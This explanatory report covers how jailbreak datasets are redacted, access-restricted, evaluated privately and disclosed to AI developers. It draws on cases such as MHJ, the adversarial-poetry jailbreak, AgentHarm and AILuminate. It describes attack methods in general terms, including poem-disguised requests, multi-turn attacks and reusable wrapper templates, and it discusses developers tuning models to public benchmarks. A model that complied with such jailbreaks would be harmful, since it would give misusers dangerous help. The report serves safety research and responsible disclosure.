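Before publishing a jailbreak dataset, a team can delete a phone number, blank a column or hold back a whole subject. A thorough team would sort its records by hazard, remove personal data, drop or shorten harmful answers, mask operational details, withhold templates and code, ask specialists to review what remains, and record what it removed.

The paper-plane record can illustrate the common removal techniques. Suppose folding instructions were dangerous and contributor 17 had typed "I'm Ana, call me at 555-0142" into the attack prompt.

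| Technique | What the publisher releases | What a reader can still get |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | "I'm Ana, call me at [PHONE]" | Ana's name |
| Classifier filtering | Nothing, if a program scores the response as dangerous | Any dangerous record the program misses |
| Placeholders | "Fold the [PART] to the [PLACE]" | The number and order of the folds |
| Truncation | The first of the eight steps | Evidence that the model complied, and a start |
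| Paraphrase | "The model gave correct folding instructions" | The fact that the attack worked |
| Question without answer | "Explain how to fold a paper plane" | An idea of what to ask |
| Scores without text | "Assistant A: 8 harmful answers in 10 attempts" | How weak Assistant A's safeguards are |

### Sorting records by hazard

The best-documented example of sorting comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a dataset that contains no jailbreaks. Its 4,157 multiple-choice questions test whether a model has knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber weapons. To measure dangerous knowledge without releasing it, the team divided knowledge into three levels. Green is general science, red is directly hazardous information, and yellow is information close to red, such as an earlier step or a single component. The benchmark contains only yellow questions.

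In the paper plane example, a green question might ask what paper is made of, and a yellow question might ask which weight of paper holds a crease best. The eight folds would be red.

The records in a jailbreak dataset need to be sorted by more than subject, because a record on a harmless subject can still be dangerous. For example, the template in a record about paper planes may work just as well on a request about weapons. A team that sorted only by subject would mark that record safe and publish the template with it.

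A team with hundreds of thousands of records will want a classifier to do the first pass. This is risky for attack prompts, which are written to evade classifiers, and Young's tests suggest that even a filter that scores well could miss most new attacks. The team would probably do better to run the classifier on the seed request and the response, which are usually less disguised.

### Removing personal data

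Anthropic's 2022 dataset included a cluster of 916 attacks in which crowdworkers tried to get personal details out of the assistant. Ganguli and colleagues searched for such details with a regular expression, a pattern that matches text of a given form, such as three digits, a hyphen and four more digits. They removed every matching record before publishing the rest. The assistant had plainly made up some of the matching details, but others, such as social security numbers, were hard to check, so the team preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

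Pattern matching works well on anything with a fixed format. Anthropic's regular expression, which the paper prints in full, matches US addresses, phone numbers, email addresses, dates of birth, social security numbers and card numbers. It can't detect names or employers, and it would miss a London address because it requires a US state and a five-digit postal code. It can also wrongly flag harmless text, such as a product code formatted like a phone number. The team warned of both missed matches and false ones.

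It also checked a sample of the matches by hand. This works well for finding false alarms, but the personal details a filter misses are in the records that didn't match, and finding those takes a lot of reading. Suppose 400 of 40,000 records contain personal details and the filter catches 90% of them, leaving 40. Someone who reads 500 of the remaining records at random has about a 60% chance of finding none of the 40. Even if a sample of 500 has no problems, it only shows, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.6% of the remaining records have one, which here could still be more than 200 records.

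Workers can also reveal who they are without typing anything a filter would catch. Anthropic replaced its workers' identities with arbitrary numbers, but each worker kept the same number throughout. If a worker mentions a town in one conversation and an unusual job in another, a reader can link both details to the same person. The dataset also records which of two hiring platforms each worker came from. Only 17 of the 324 came from the smaller one, Upwork, so anyone who knows that a person did this work through Upwork can narrow the search to 17 people. The datasheet, a standard questionnaire that accompanies the data, gives "No" as the answer to whether anyone could identify individuals from the dataset. That seems too confident for free text written by people whose task was to be offensive.

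Deleting the contributor numbers would have stopped researchers from grouping records by contributor. That grouping is how they know that about 50 people wrote most of the attacks, which anyone training a model on the data needs to know. A publisher could keep the numbers and drop the platform column, which fewer people need.

### Dropping or shortening harmful answers

Before releasing its Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ) dataset, Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, deleted everything the models wrote and kept the system prompts and everything the human red teamers wrote. It also removed many whole topics in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The dataset comes from *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), for which experienced red teamers held conversations with models protected by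 recent research defenses. The public version has 2,912 prompts from 537 conversations in which the jailbreak succeeded.

Deleting the answers gives limited protection. Apart from one closed system, the defenses on the team's main test were open source and ran on Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, so a reader can set up the same model, send it the same messages and get something like the missing answers. The deletion mainly stops people from reading harmful text directly in the dataset. The risk from regenerated answers is limited because a small model from 2024 can't provide much dangerous information. Removing whole topics protects more, because it leaves no questions or attacks on those topics for a reader to replay.

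Anyone redacting a conversation also has to read both sides of it, because people refer back to what they have just read. If the publisher blanks the assistant's folding instructions but keeps the contributor's next message, "OK, I've folded the top corners to the middle, now what?", the first fold is still in the published text. More than 90% of the successful attacks on MHJ's main set of test requests took more than one turn, so this problem applies to almost the whole dataset.

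Truncation is a milder measure in which the publisher keeps only the opening of each answer, which is often enough to show whether the model refused. But a model can start to help and then stop, as in Ganguli's paper, where an assistant answered at first and held back as the conversation grew more harmful. Someone who saw only the beginning would count that as a complete failure of the safeguards.

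Some publishers avoid the problem by releasing only questions. *ClearHarm* (Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) contains 179 questions about biological, chemical, nuclear, conventional and cyber weapons. The team, from FAR.AI, thought older benchmarks contained too many requests that a model might reasonably answer, such as requests for medical advice or arguments for extreme political opinions, so it wanted "single-use" questions, whose answers would help only someone planning harm.

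The published questions are the most harmful available, but like other seed requests, they name a goal without showing how to reach it. The team got them by asking a commercial chatbot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for categories and examples, so they probably contain little that a misuser couldn't have thought of. They are also useful for testing jailbreaks, many of which had looked very effective on older benchmarks but were much less helpful for getting this kind of information in the team's early tests. The set is big enough for testing models, though too small to train them.

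### What researchers lose without the answers

The most serious loss from removing model responses is that nobody outside the team can check the judge's grading. Hong and colleagues could catch a judge contradicting itself only because they had saved the responses. They also publish the responses behind their rankings, so others can regrade them and see whether the rankings change.

Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) published the scores but not the model responses from their study, *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*. They rewrote 20 harmful requests as poems, tried them on 25 models and counted 62% of the responses as unsafe. Three AI judges voted on each response. As a check, human annotators rated 600 responses and largely agreed with the judges.

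The labeling rules counted a response as unsafe if it contained instructions for doing harm or simply went along with a harmful request. The 62% may therefore include answers that would be no use to anyone, but readers can't tell how many without seeing the responses. The team chose open-weight models as judges so that outsiders could audit the work, but outsiders can't rerun the judges on the responses because those were not released.

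Published scores allow some checking. The paper's text gives a success rate of 45–55% for Anthropic's Claude models, while its table lists 10%, 35% and 45% for the three tested. Readers can catch this error because both sets of numbers are published, but nobody outside the lab could tell if the judges had mislabeled a hundred answers.

Other researchers can sometimes regenerate missing answers, as with MHJ, but not if the answers came from a closed model that its provider has since changed or retired. A team that removes a closed model's answers before release should therefore keep a private copy, even if it never plans to publish them.

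How much removing content hurts people who train classifiers depends on what the classifier reads. A filter for incoming requests can be trained without the model's answers. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), a study of small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, draws on 13 public red-team sources and takes only the request from each record, for a total of 69,454 requests. Anthropic's 2022 data supplied 4,202 of these, each the first message a crowdworker typed. Anthropic could have withheld all of its assistant's replies without affecting this use of the data.

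A filter that checks a model's output has to learn what harmful answers look like, and it is hard to test without examples of them. WMDP's multiple-choice format makes the benchmark safer to publish, but *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) points out that it can't be used to evaluate output filters, because the model's answer is a single letter and a filter can't distinguish a harmful "C" from a harmless one.

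Little is known about how much redacting a dataset weakens the classifiers trained on it. A straightforward test would be to train the same classifier on the original and redacted versions, then compare the results on new examples. Any team with an unredacted copy could run this test, but published results are hard to find.

### Masking operational details

A publisher can show what kind of answer a model gave without revealing the answer itself by replacing the specifics with placeholders. This keeps the structure, so a reader can still see, for example, that the assistant listed eight folds in order. The publisher can hide more by paraphrasing the answer and reporting only that the assistant gave correct instructions, but readers then have to trust the person who wrote the paraphrase.

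Placeholders protect less than they appear to because the surrounding text gives clues about what was removed. Anyone who has made a paper plane can complete "Fold the [PART] to the center line, then fold the wings down". Language models are especially good at this because they learn by predicting missing words. A team can test its masking by asking a capable open-weight model to fill in the blanks and having a specialist count the correct guesses. If the model gets most of them right, the masking provides little protection, although the removed details may not have been very secret to begin with.

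A publisher might replace a material's name with the same placeholder, such as "[MATERIAL 3]", throughout a dataset so that researchers can follow it from one record to another. This consistency is also a weakness, because a single record left unmasked reveals what the placeholder means in all the others.

Masked text can also mislead a classifier. If placeholders appear only in harmful records, the classifier may learn to treat square brackets as a sign of harm, which will not help it classify real messages. A publisher can reduce the problem by masking similar words in the harmless records.

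### Withholding templates and code

Many of these techniques redact the model's response but leave the jailbreak prompt unchanged. A record with a blank response and an intact template may look carefully redacted, but a misuser can still use the template for other requests.

Each conversation in MHJ comes with a label for the main tactic, the time the attack took, and the red teamer's comments on why they designed it that way. Because the team released only successful attacks, readers know that each one worked even without a success label. These details show how people break defenses, which makes them useful to attackers as well as to the researchers the release was meant to help.

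Li and colleagues judged that MHJ added little risk because many other collections of handmade jailbreaks were already in wide circulation. This marginal-risk argument leaves open whether the older jailbreaks would have worked as well. The decision to release MHJ is easier to accept because most of the attacks targeted research defenses that few people relied on, rather than a leading commercial model.

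*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* shows how easily jailbreak templates can be separated from their original requests. Its dataset has 69,454 requests and 261 "wrappers", text that goes around a request to make a model comply. Most of the sources for the wrappers were also public, including the collection by Shen's team. In principle, pairing every wrapper with every request could make about 18 million attack prompts. Most would probably fail on a current model, but with so many possible combinations, it matters little whether the answer to any one of the original requests is blank.

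The poetry team withheld the attacks as well as the answers. Its paper replaces the 20 poems with a harmless one about a baker, which has the same form but asks how to make a cake. The researchers told WIRED that the real poems were too dangerous to share and that the method was "probably easier than one might think" (*Poems Can Trick AI Into Helping You Make a Nuclear Weapon*, 2025).

This reason also counts against withholding the 20 examples, because if the method is easy, anyone who reads the paper's title can try it without them. One of the researchers told DW that the team had written the poems itself, with "limited literary ability" (*AI language models duped by poems*, 2025). The team also had an AI model turn 1,200 requests from an existing benchmark into verse, and the share of unsafe responses rose from 8% to 43%. The baker poem has a related limitation. Changing the subject hides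 the dangerous content, but the poem still shows the form that got past the safeguards.

Withholding the poems still had some value. They worked more often than the automated versions, and eight of the 20 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The paper also lists each poem's success rate by topic. Developers can use that list to see which kinds of request need attention, but if the lab had published the poems with it, people intending misuse could have seen which one to copy. Withholding the poems probably prevented some easy copying for a while, but it also made the results harder to check.

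In January 2026, the same lab withheld more in a follow-up on another disguise. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) omits the prompts and outputs, and describes the template only in general terms because full disclosure would make the attack easy to repeat. The lab says qualified professionals can still reproduce the set-up from the description, and it considers requests for more material case by case. But a capable attacker could probably reproduce it too, particularly with help from an AI model. By April the lab seems to have become more open. Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) name and describe five related methods in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, and link to a public repository for their 7,047-item benchmark.

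*JailBound* (2026) takes the same risk as *David vs. Goliath*. It withholds its attack records, generated prompts and trained models but releases its code and overall results, so other people may be able to regenerate the prompts. A team in this position should give the release package to a colleague who hasn't seen the private files and ask them to rebuild as much of the withheld material as they can in a day. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* keeps its exact set of attacks private, partly for a similar reason and partly to stop developers from tuning their models to the test.

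### Having specialists review what remains

The people who write attacks often can't tell how dangerous the answers are. Ganguli's team was unsure how to rate instructions for bombs or drugs, because rating them takes knowledge of weapons and chemistry that its crowdworkers may not have had. Scale AI's red teamers were far more experienced, but they had no technical background in biosecurity and struggled to write attacks on that subject in the 30 minutes they were given for attacks on other subjects.

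For WMDP, Li and colleagues asked specialists to flag any question they considered sensitive by their own standards, and removed flagged questions immediately, without a vote. Most concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two additional experts checked every question in those subjects. Lawyers then assessed the benchmark under US export-control rules, which restrict sharing certain technical information with foreigners. Scale AI's team did the same legal check for MHJ.

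Letting any one expert remove a question makes sense when releasing a dangerous question would do much more harm than losing a good one. Several experts also catch more dangerous questions than one does. If each had an 80% chance of spotting a dangerous question and they worked independently, three of them would miss fewer than 1 in 100. In practice they would miss more, because experts have similar training and overlook similar things. A legal check doesn't make up for these misses, because publishing a template can be legal and still be a bad idea.

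WMDP also offers a rare measurement of how redaction affects a benchmark's results. The team removed 122 sensitive biology questions, about 7% of the total, and kept them as a private test set. Two open-weight models had similar accuracy on the private questions and the 1,520 public ones. Their accuracy on the two sets was still similar after the team used a technique called unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge from the models. Unlearning cut the public biology scores from 65.5% to 29.3% for one model and from 76.3% to 30.9% for the other, compared with 25% for guessing.

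Removing the most dangerous questions hardly changed what the benchmark measured. But only 122 questions were kept private, so a difference of about eight points could be chance, and the two models tested are now old. The result also applies only to multiple-choice questions about knowledge. A jailbreak dataset may not keep its value as well after losing its most effective attacks, since those may be the ones developers most need to see. Other teams could still copy the method by keeping the records they remove, running their main test on both the removed and the released records, and publishing the difference without the removed records.

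### Recording what was removed

People who use a redacted dataset need to know what was removed, or they will draw wrong conclusions from it. For example, someone who counted topics in MHJ without knowing that the publisher had removed many of the biology conversations might conclude that red teamers rarely get models to help with biology.

Anthropic's datasheet usefully discloses that a filter removed records with possible personal data, refers readers to the exact expression, and notes that some details may remain and that the company kept the raw data. But the paper gives the same number, 38,961, for the attacks collected and the attacks released, so those totals don't show how many records the filter removed. Li's team reports removing "many behaviors" from MHJ, whereas a specific number is available for WMDP, which makes it possible to compare the public and private questions.

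A record of removals can reveal too much. The WMDP paper says its developers couldn't publicly list every area of biology with dangerous uses, so even a table of deleted topics might have revealed too much. A publisher can use broad categories instead. For the paper-plane record, the public note might read "response removed, operational detail; one phone number masked", while the private log records the reviewer's name and the file that holds the original.

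A note that a response was removed should appear in the record as well as in the documentation, because the documentation could get lost when someone merges the dataset into a collection such as JailbreakDB. Leaving the response field empty is especially risky, since a program may treat the blank as the model's actual output and count the attack as a failure. Writing "[RESPONSE REMOVED BY PUBLISHER]" in the field prevents that mistake.

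## Restricted access and partial release

A publisher can control who gets the complete records of a jailbreak dataset, or publish some records and hold back the rest, instead of giving every reader the same redacted version. Either way, specialists can still work with the full text, but so can anyone who gets access under false pretenses.

### Accepting terms

The weakest access restriction requires visitors to log in and accept some conditions. *JBRL robustness eval*, a dataset on the hosting site Hugging Face, is restricted this way. It records an automated red-teamer's attacks on protected chat models, including prompts about weapons of mass destruction and the responses from successful jailbreaks. Its page restricts access to "authorized defensive-security research" but describes no check on who is authorized. Visitors share their contact details and agree to use the data only for evaluating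 and improving safety.

Requiring users to register before downloading a dataset keeps out programs that collect text from open web pages, which reduces accidental contamination of training data. It also deters people who don't want their name attached to the download and lets the publisher contact users about corrections. It does not stop someone who opens a throwaway account and lies.

The 179 questions in the JBRL dataset come from ClearHarm, which Hollinsworth and colleagues released openly. The gate therefore mainly protects the attack prompts and the answers. The dataset had 10 downloads in a recent month. At that rate, somebody could read each month's applications in about an hour, so such a weak gate is hard to justify for this material.

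SORRY-Bench has stricter terms for milder content. It contains 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories, plus 20 reworded versions of each, and no model responses. The license in the *Dataset Card for SORRY-Bench Dataset (2025/03)* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2025) forbids users from redistributing the data. The publishers can demand that users delete their copies and confirm it in writing, and can end the license at any time "for any reason or for no reason". But users can accept these terms with a click, and the dataset had 1,129 downloads in a month.

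Accepting terms takes researchers very little time. PyRIT, Microsoft's tool for testing AI systems, can download SORRY-Bench automatically with a Hugging Face account token, so both researchers and people planning misuse would need to accept the license only once.

### Checking identity and affiliation

Applicants for access to *JailbreakQR* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2025) are asked to identify themselves. The dataset has 400 pairs of jailbreak prompts and responses. Experienced annotators labeled each pair as failed, partially successful or successful and gave their reasons. People who build automated judges can check the judges' verdicts against these labels.

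The form has fields for an institutional email address and an ORCID, a free identification number for researchers. An applicant who has only one of these enters "PLACEHOLDER" in the other field. The publishers reject anyone who provides neither, and a rejected applicant can't apply again.

An applicant who replies to a message sent to an institutional email address probably belongs to the institution, but thousands of undergraduates could pass the same check. Anyone can register for an ORCID, so a new number with no publications attached proves almost nothing. ORCID records are also public, so an applicant could enter a well-known professor's number unless the publisher requires them to log in through ORCID.

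An identity check stops people who insist on staying anonymous, and it makes others hesitate because the publisher could report them. It can't detect bad intentions in someone with a real university address.

### Signing an agreement

JailbreakQR's users must also accept a data-use agreement that prohibits commercial use, spreading harmful content and redistribution without permission. A stronger agreement would require a signature from someone at the applicant's institution, which would give the institution a reason to supervise its staff.

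A contract doesn't physically prevent a recipient from sharing the dataset, so the publisher has to discover any breach, work out who was responsible and be willing to act. A small academic team is unlikely to sue a stranger in another country. Publishers can trace leaks by putting a different harmless record in each recipient's copy, so that they can tell whose copy was leaked. A careful leaker who compared two copies could find and delete these records.

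MLCommons has more power over companies, because they want a good grade on its AILuminate benchmark. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) lists the penalties for breaking the benchmark's rules, which include public corrections and a permanent ban, even for accidental violations. These penalties can discourage a company from gaming the test, but they don't deter a misuser who has no product to grade.

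### Reviewing each request

A reviewer can ask what an applicant needs and why, then release only that part of the dataset. For example, someone building an output filter may need harmful answers but not the templates that produced them.

The AAIMES Network, a group of government bodies that evaluate AI, recommends in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that the most sensitive material, such as data on weapons or cyberattacks, go only to vetted recipients who need it for a legitimate purpose. Everyone else should get an account of how the evaluators made and checked the dataset, perhaps with some synthetic examples. The network distinguishes between members of the public, trusted organizations (such as governments and oversight bodies) and the model's developers, who may need full details of a weakness to repair it.

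Reviewers who assess each request individually can reject applicants whose stated purpose makes no sense. They may still approve a qualified person who gives a plausible one but intends misuse, and a thief can later steal the files from an honest recipient. Review also takes expertise and time, which the publisher has to keep providing for as long as the dataset is available.

### Running the test for others

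The strictest option is to share the data with nobody. A researcher with a new filter sends it to the data holder, who runs it on the private prompts and returns the scores. The researcher never receives the prompts, so they can't leak them.

Testing systems without sharing the prompts works well for filters and open-weight models, which the data holder can run on its own computers. Closed models are harder, because the data holder normally has to send its prompts to the developer's servers. The developer can promise not to keep them, but the data holder has to trust that promise.

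In 2026, Google and several partners tested a way around this. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how it works:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the code that will run and on who will see the results.
2. One of them starts a secure enclave, a computing environment whose chip encrypts everything in memory so that even the cloud provider can't read it.
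3. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of its software, and both sides check that it matches what they agreed.
4. The developer sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the prompts, both encrypted.
5. The enclave runs the test and releases the results, and then its operator shuts it down.

The nonprofit AVERI used this method to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on AILuminate prompts that no model had processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the prompts or the responses, and the evaluators could not see the model's parameters. OpenMined makes the software that coordinated the tests. Its earlier trial, in 2024, used an old model and a public dataset, so neither side had confidential material to protect.

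The 2026 tests still required some trust in Google. They ran on Google's cloud, Google's services verified the fingerprint, and AVERI could not inspect all the code that ran the model. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, acknowledge these limits. The method protects an evaluator well against carelessness, but less well against deliberate cheating by Google.

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, expect double-blind evaluation to matter most for sensitive subjects such as cybersecurity. With jailbreak data, however, a developer that can't see the prompts can't use them to fix its model, so the evaluator would still need to send it at least some of the failures separately.

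### Publishing part of a dataset

0DIN, a Mozilla program that collects reports of weaknesses in AI models, publishes more detail for some records in its public corpus than for others. According to Thal (2026) in *Public Disclosures Corpus on Hugging Face and Mozilla Data Collective*, most records contain only general information, such as the type of weakness, the affected model and a summary of the risk. A small, reviewed subset also includes the prompts that triggered the weakness, the model's responses, variations for different industries and patterns for detecting the attack.

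0DIN reviews records to decide which are safe to publish in full. It doesn't appear to restrict who may read those records, and the license lets anyone share copies. This is a reasonable way to handle weaknesses that developers have fixed, since it avoids vetting thousands of readers. But if the reviewers clear a record by mistake, anyone could read it, and 0DIN plans to keep adding records to the fully published subset.

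MLCommons divides the prompts in its AILuminate benchmark into sets to protect the test. It drew the two main sets at random from the same pool. Most of the prompts are plain or lightly disguised harmful requests.

| Part | Prompts | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Demo set, taken from the practice set | 1,200 | Anyone |
| Full practice set | 12,000 | People who ask MLCommons |
| Official set | 12,000 | Nobody outside; MLCommons uses it to grade systems |

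MLCommons described this arrangement when it announced the demo set, but its benchmark page now lists all 12,000 practice prompts as "public". MLCommons also keeps reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set.

The judge is also partly secret. Developers can practice locally with an open-source judge, or online with the private one that MLCommons uses for official grades. Ghosh and colleagues don't disclose exactly how the private judge works, because a developer could otherwise build it into a product as a filter and get a perfect score even if the product wasn't perfectly safe.

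*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) withholds a smaller share of its tasks. The benchmark tests whether AI agents, models that use software tools to complete tasks, will carry out harmful instructions. It has 440 tasks, made from four versions each of 110 basic tasks. Of these, 44 are for adjusting a method before the test, 264 are for public testing and 132 are private. The researchers run the private tasks only on their own copies of models, in a cloud service that doesn't pass the inputs to the models' developers.

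The public files of *AgentHarm* contain a canary string, which is distinctive text that developers can search for when removing test material from their training data. The string protects the test only if developers look for it. At least one other Hugging Face user has posted a copy of the dataset. This wasn't a leak, because anyone could download the original without requesting access, but the team now controls only the part it never published.

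### When public and private scores diverge

A private set can reveal that a developer has trained its model on the public one. Suppose two models take both AILuminate tests, with these invented results:

| | Harmful responses, practice set | Harmful responses, official set |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 120 of 12,000 (1.0%) | 126 of 12,000 (1.05%) |
| Model B | 48 of 12,000 (0.4%) | 300 of 12,000 (2.5%) |

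Because MLCommons drew both sets at random, a model trained on neither should do about equally well on both. With 12,000 prompts in each set and rates this low, chance would rarely produce a gap above about 0.3 percentage points. Model A's gap is well within that range. Model B's is seven times as large, so it has probably learned the practice prompts or something very close to them.

AILuminate grades models against a reference system. If that system gave harmful responses to 1% of the prompts in each set, Model B would earn "Very Good" on the practice prompts but only "Fair" on the official ones. A buyer who saw only the practice result would pick B over A, even though A is the better choice.

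Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite a case in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from a coding competition site and none of ten recent ones. The samples are tiny, but a difference that large is hard to explain by luck.

Smaller gaps between public and private results need more careful interpretation. When AgentHarm was released, Claude 3 Opus refused 85.2% of the public tasks but only 66.7% of the private ones without any jailbreak. Training on the published tasks can't explain this gap, because Anthropic had finished the model months before AgentHarm came out. GPT-4o refused almost the same share of both sets, 48.9% and 49.2%.

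The two sets must therefore have differed in ways that affected Claude more than GPT-4o. The private set is also small, and its 132 tasks are probably versions of 33 basic ones, so one unusual basic task can count four times. The gap between the sets also depends on the measure. AgentHarm's harm score, which includes partial credit for harmful tasks, was nearly the same for Claude 3 Opus on both sets, at 14.4% and 15.8%. A team that wants to detect contamination should choose its measure in advance and compare each new model's gap with those of models older than the benchmark.

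Equal scores on AILuminate's practice and official prompts don't prove that a model is safe. Both sets came from the same suppliers, so training on one may improve a model's score on the other without helping much against real users. The AAIMES Network warns that developers can also use published items to generate similar training material. It concludes that only withholding a large share of a test substantially reduces contamination, though evaluators still disagree about how much to withhold. Only 5% of AILuminate's 24,000 prompts are available for anyone to download, while AgentHarm published 70% of its tasks.

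### Who gets in

Access requirements favor people with well-known employers. A university or company researcher can meet JailbreakQR's requirement with a work email address, while an independent researcher has to rely on an ORCID. Rejecting a bare ORCID as too weak would shut out independent researchers, but accepting it would let almost anyone in. The ban on second applications also means that a newcomer who misread the form and typed "PLACEHOLDER" in both fields could lose access permanently.

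Publishers seldom report whom they refuse, so it is unknown how often they turn away researchers without an institution. They could publish the number of applications, the share they accept and the usual wait, with separate figures for applicants with and without an institution. They could also allow appeals, and accept a reference from an established researcher or a record of responsible reporting in place of an institutional affiliation.

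Data holders could make access fairer by running tests for outsiders, because scoring a stranger's filter is less risky than sending the stranger their prompts. Double-blind testing could also help evaluators whom a developer doesn't trust with its model. According to Trask and colleagues, evaluators without close ties to a developer rarely get a copy of a leading closed model. So far, though, the evaluators in such tests have been a government institute and an established nonprofit. The main obstacle is negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code, both of which a lone researcher would struggle to do.

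Private data also give power to whoever holds them. Truong and colleagues point to Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers and also ranks models on private tests. Its customers' models could do well because their training data resemble the tests, which would be hard for outsiders to check. The team proposes keeping the questions private but publishing what the test measures, how it was validated and how its makers run it. They compare this to the SAT, the American college admissions test, whose makers keep live questions secret but publish detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. Publishing the design would answer many doubts about a benchmark's purpose, though critics still couldn't check individual labels.

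Restrictions can slow replication even for people who have access. The March 2025 version of SORRY-Bench dropped a category on impersonation because its definition was ambiguous and most models complied anyway. The *SORRY-Bench* entry in AIMS, a Stanford database, still lists 450 items, while the newer version has 440 before rewording. Scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable, so researchers need to say which they used. The publishers' right to demand deletion could also make an older result impossible to repeat. The publishers could avoid this by keeping every numbered version available to approved users, unless a record turns out to be dangerous.

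Restricted datasets can still leak, and the risk rises with the number of recipients. If each recipient independently had a hypothetical 1% chance of leaking the data, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18% with 20 recipients and 87% with 200. Public evidence on leaks from restricted jailbreak datasets is scarce. Known cases of test material ending up in training data mostly involve open benchmarks, so they provide little evidence of how well access restrictions work.

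A leak after a year is better than immediate open publication if developers have used the year to fix the weakness. That reasoning doesn't cover complete weapons instructions, so a publisher that wants to share those should give them to very few recipients or run the tests itself.

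## Telling developers before publishing

Delaying publication helps developers fix a weakness only if they know about it. Security researchers therefore practice coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the affected developers privately and gives them time to act before publishing. The software industry has used this practice for about three decades. AI companies have adopted it for flaws in their websites and apps, but their arrangements for jailbreaks are much less consistent.

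### How it works for software

Suppose a researcher finds that strangers can read other people's messages in a popular email program. Coordinated disclosure would run roughly like this:

1. The researcher reports the flaw privately, with enough detail for the program's maker to reproduce it.
2. The maker confirms the flaw and judges how serious it is.
3. They agree on an embargo, often a few months, during which neither publishes.
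4. If other programs have the same flaw, a coordinator brings in their makers. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this since 1988.
5. The maker releases a fix, and the researcher publishes and gets the credit.

The embargo has an end date, so a developer can't prevent publication by ignoring the report. For example, when Anthropic finds flaws in other people's software, it aims to share details after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, or after a patch comes out.

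The EU's Cyber Resilience Act now requires software manufacturers to have a disclosure process. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which disclosure greatly sped up companies' patches. But that research concerns ordinary software, and jailbreaks differ from software flaws in ways that complicate almost every step of disclosure.

### Many developers, partial fixes and permanent copies

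A software flaw usually affects one product or several that share code, but a jailbreak can work on models from companies that share no code. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, therefore treats universal jailbreaks as coordination problems that no single company can solve. At present, the person who finds the jailbreak has to do the coordinating. Longpre's team surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that their forms had from 7 to 53 fields. The team also saw little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, so a researcher who tells only one company before publishing exposes the others without warning.

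Jailbreak fixes are also harder to verify than software patches. A tester can usually check whether a patch has removed a software flaw, but the same jailbreak prompt may work 40% of the time before a fix and 3% afterwards. The finder and the developer should therefore agree in advance on what counts as fixed and how to test for it, for example by rerunning a few hundred variations of the prompt.

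Fixes can also leave many known jailbreaks working. Mozilla's 0DIN program found that 130 known jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and at least 11 on Fable 5, whose suspension in June cut the testing short. Anthropic's safeguards had clearly improved, but a researcher who assumed a new model had made an old jailbreak safe to publish could easily have been wrong.

The maker of an open-weight model can fix the next version but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. In JailbreakBench's tests, for example, a template that OpenAI had apparently blocked still worked on the open-weight Vicuna.

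### What a delay buys

The value of waiting depends on what the dataset contains and which models it affects.

| What the dataset contains | What developers can do during the delay | When further waiting stops helping |
|---|---|---|
| Attack prompts for one hosted model | Block them for every user at once | When the fix passes a retest |
| A template that works on several hosted models | Fix their own models, if someone tells each of them | At a fixed deadline, because one company may never act |
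| Attacks on an open-weight model | Improve the next version; companies that host the model can add filters | Fairly soon, because downloaded copies won't change |
| Finished harmful answers | Nothing that takes the answers back | Immediately; the publisher has to redact or restrict them instead |

Developers can repair a hosted model quickly because users don't have to install anything. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, US government testers found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that in some conditions let an attacker impersonate the user, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Those attacks combined ordinary software flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, so jailbreaks in general may take longer to fix. Anthropic took less than three weeks to block Amazon's method in Fable 5.

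Suppose a jailbreak template works on models from four companies, and a researcher tells all four on the same day. Three need 3, 14 and 40 days to fix the weakness, and the fourth never replies. Publishing immediately would leave those three exposed for a combined 57 days, or somewhat less if the publicity made them hurry. Waiting 45 days would leave only the fourth exposed, while waiting for all four to have a fix would mean never publishing.

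Delay also has drawbacks, because attackers who already know the template can keep using it and developers the researcher didn't think of remain unaware of it. This is a reason to spend the first day of an embargo testing the template on as many companies' models as possible.

A team with a large dataset also has to decide what to send. Developers told Longpre's team that they need to know the model, its version, and how and where the reporter accessed it, but most forms ask only for the model's name. A dataset with good metadata already contains most of this. If 10,000 prompts come from 30 templates, the developer will probably find the templates, with a few examples and a success rate for each, more useful than 10,000 unsorted rows. Possessing sexual material involving children, or submitting it as evidence, may be illegal, so the team should ask the responsible authorities how to report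 it.

### Where a finder can report a jailbreak

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 AI companies and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

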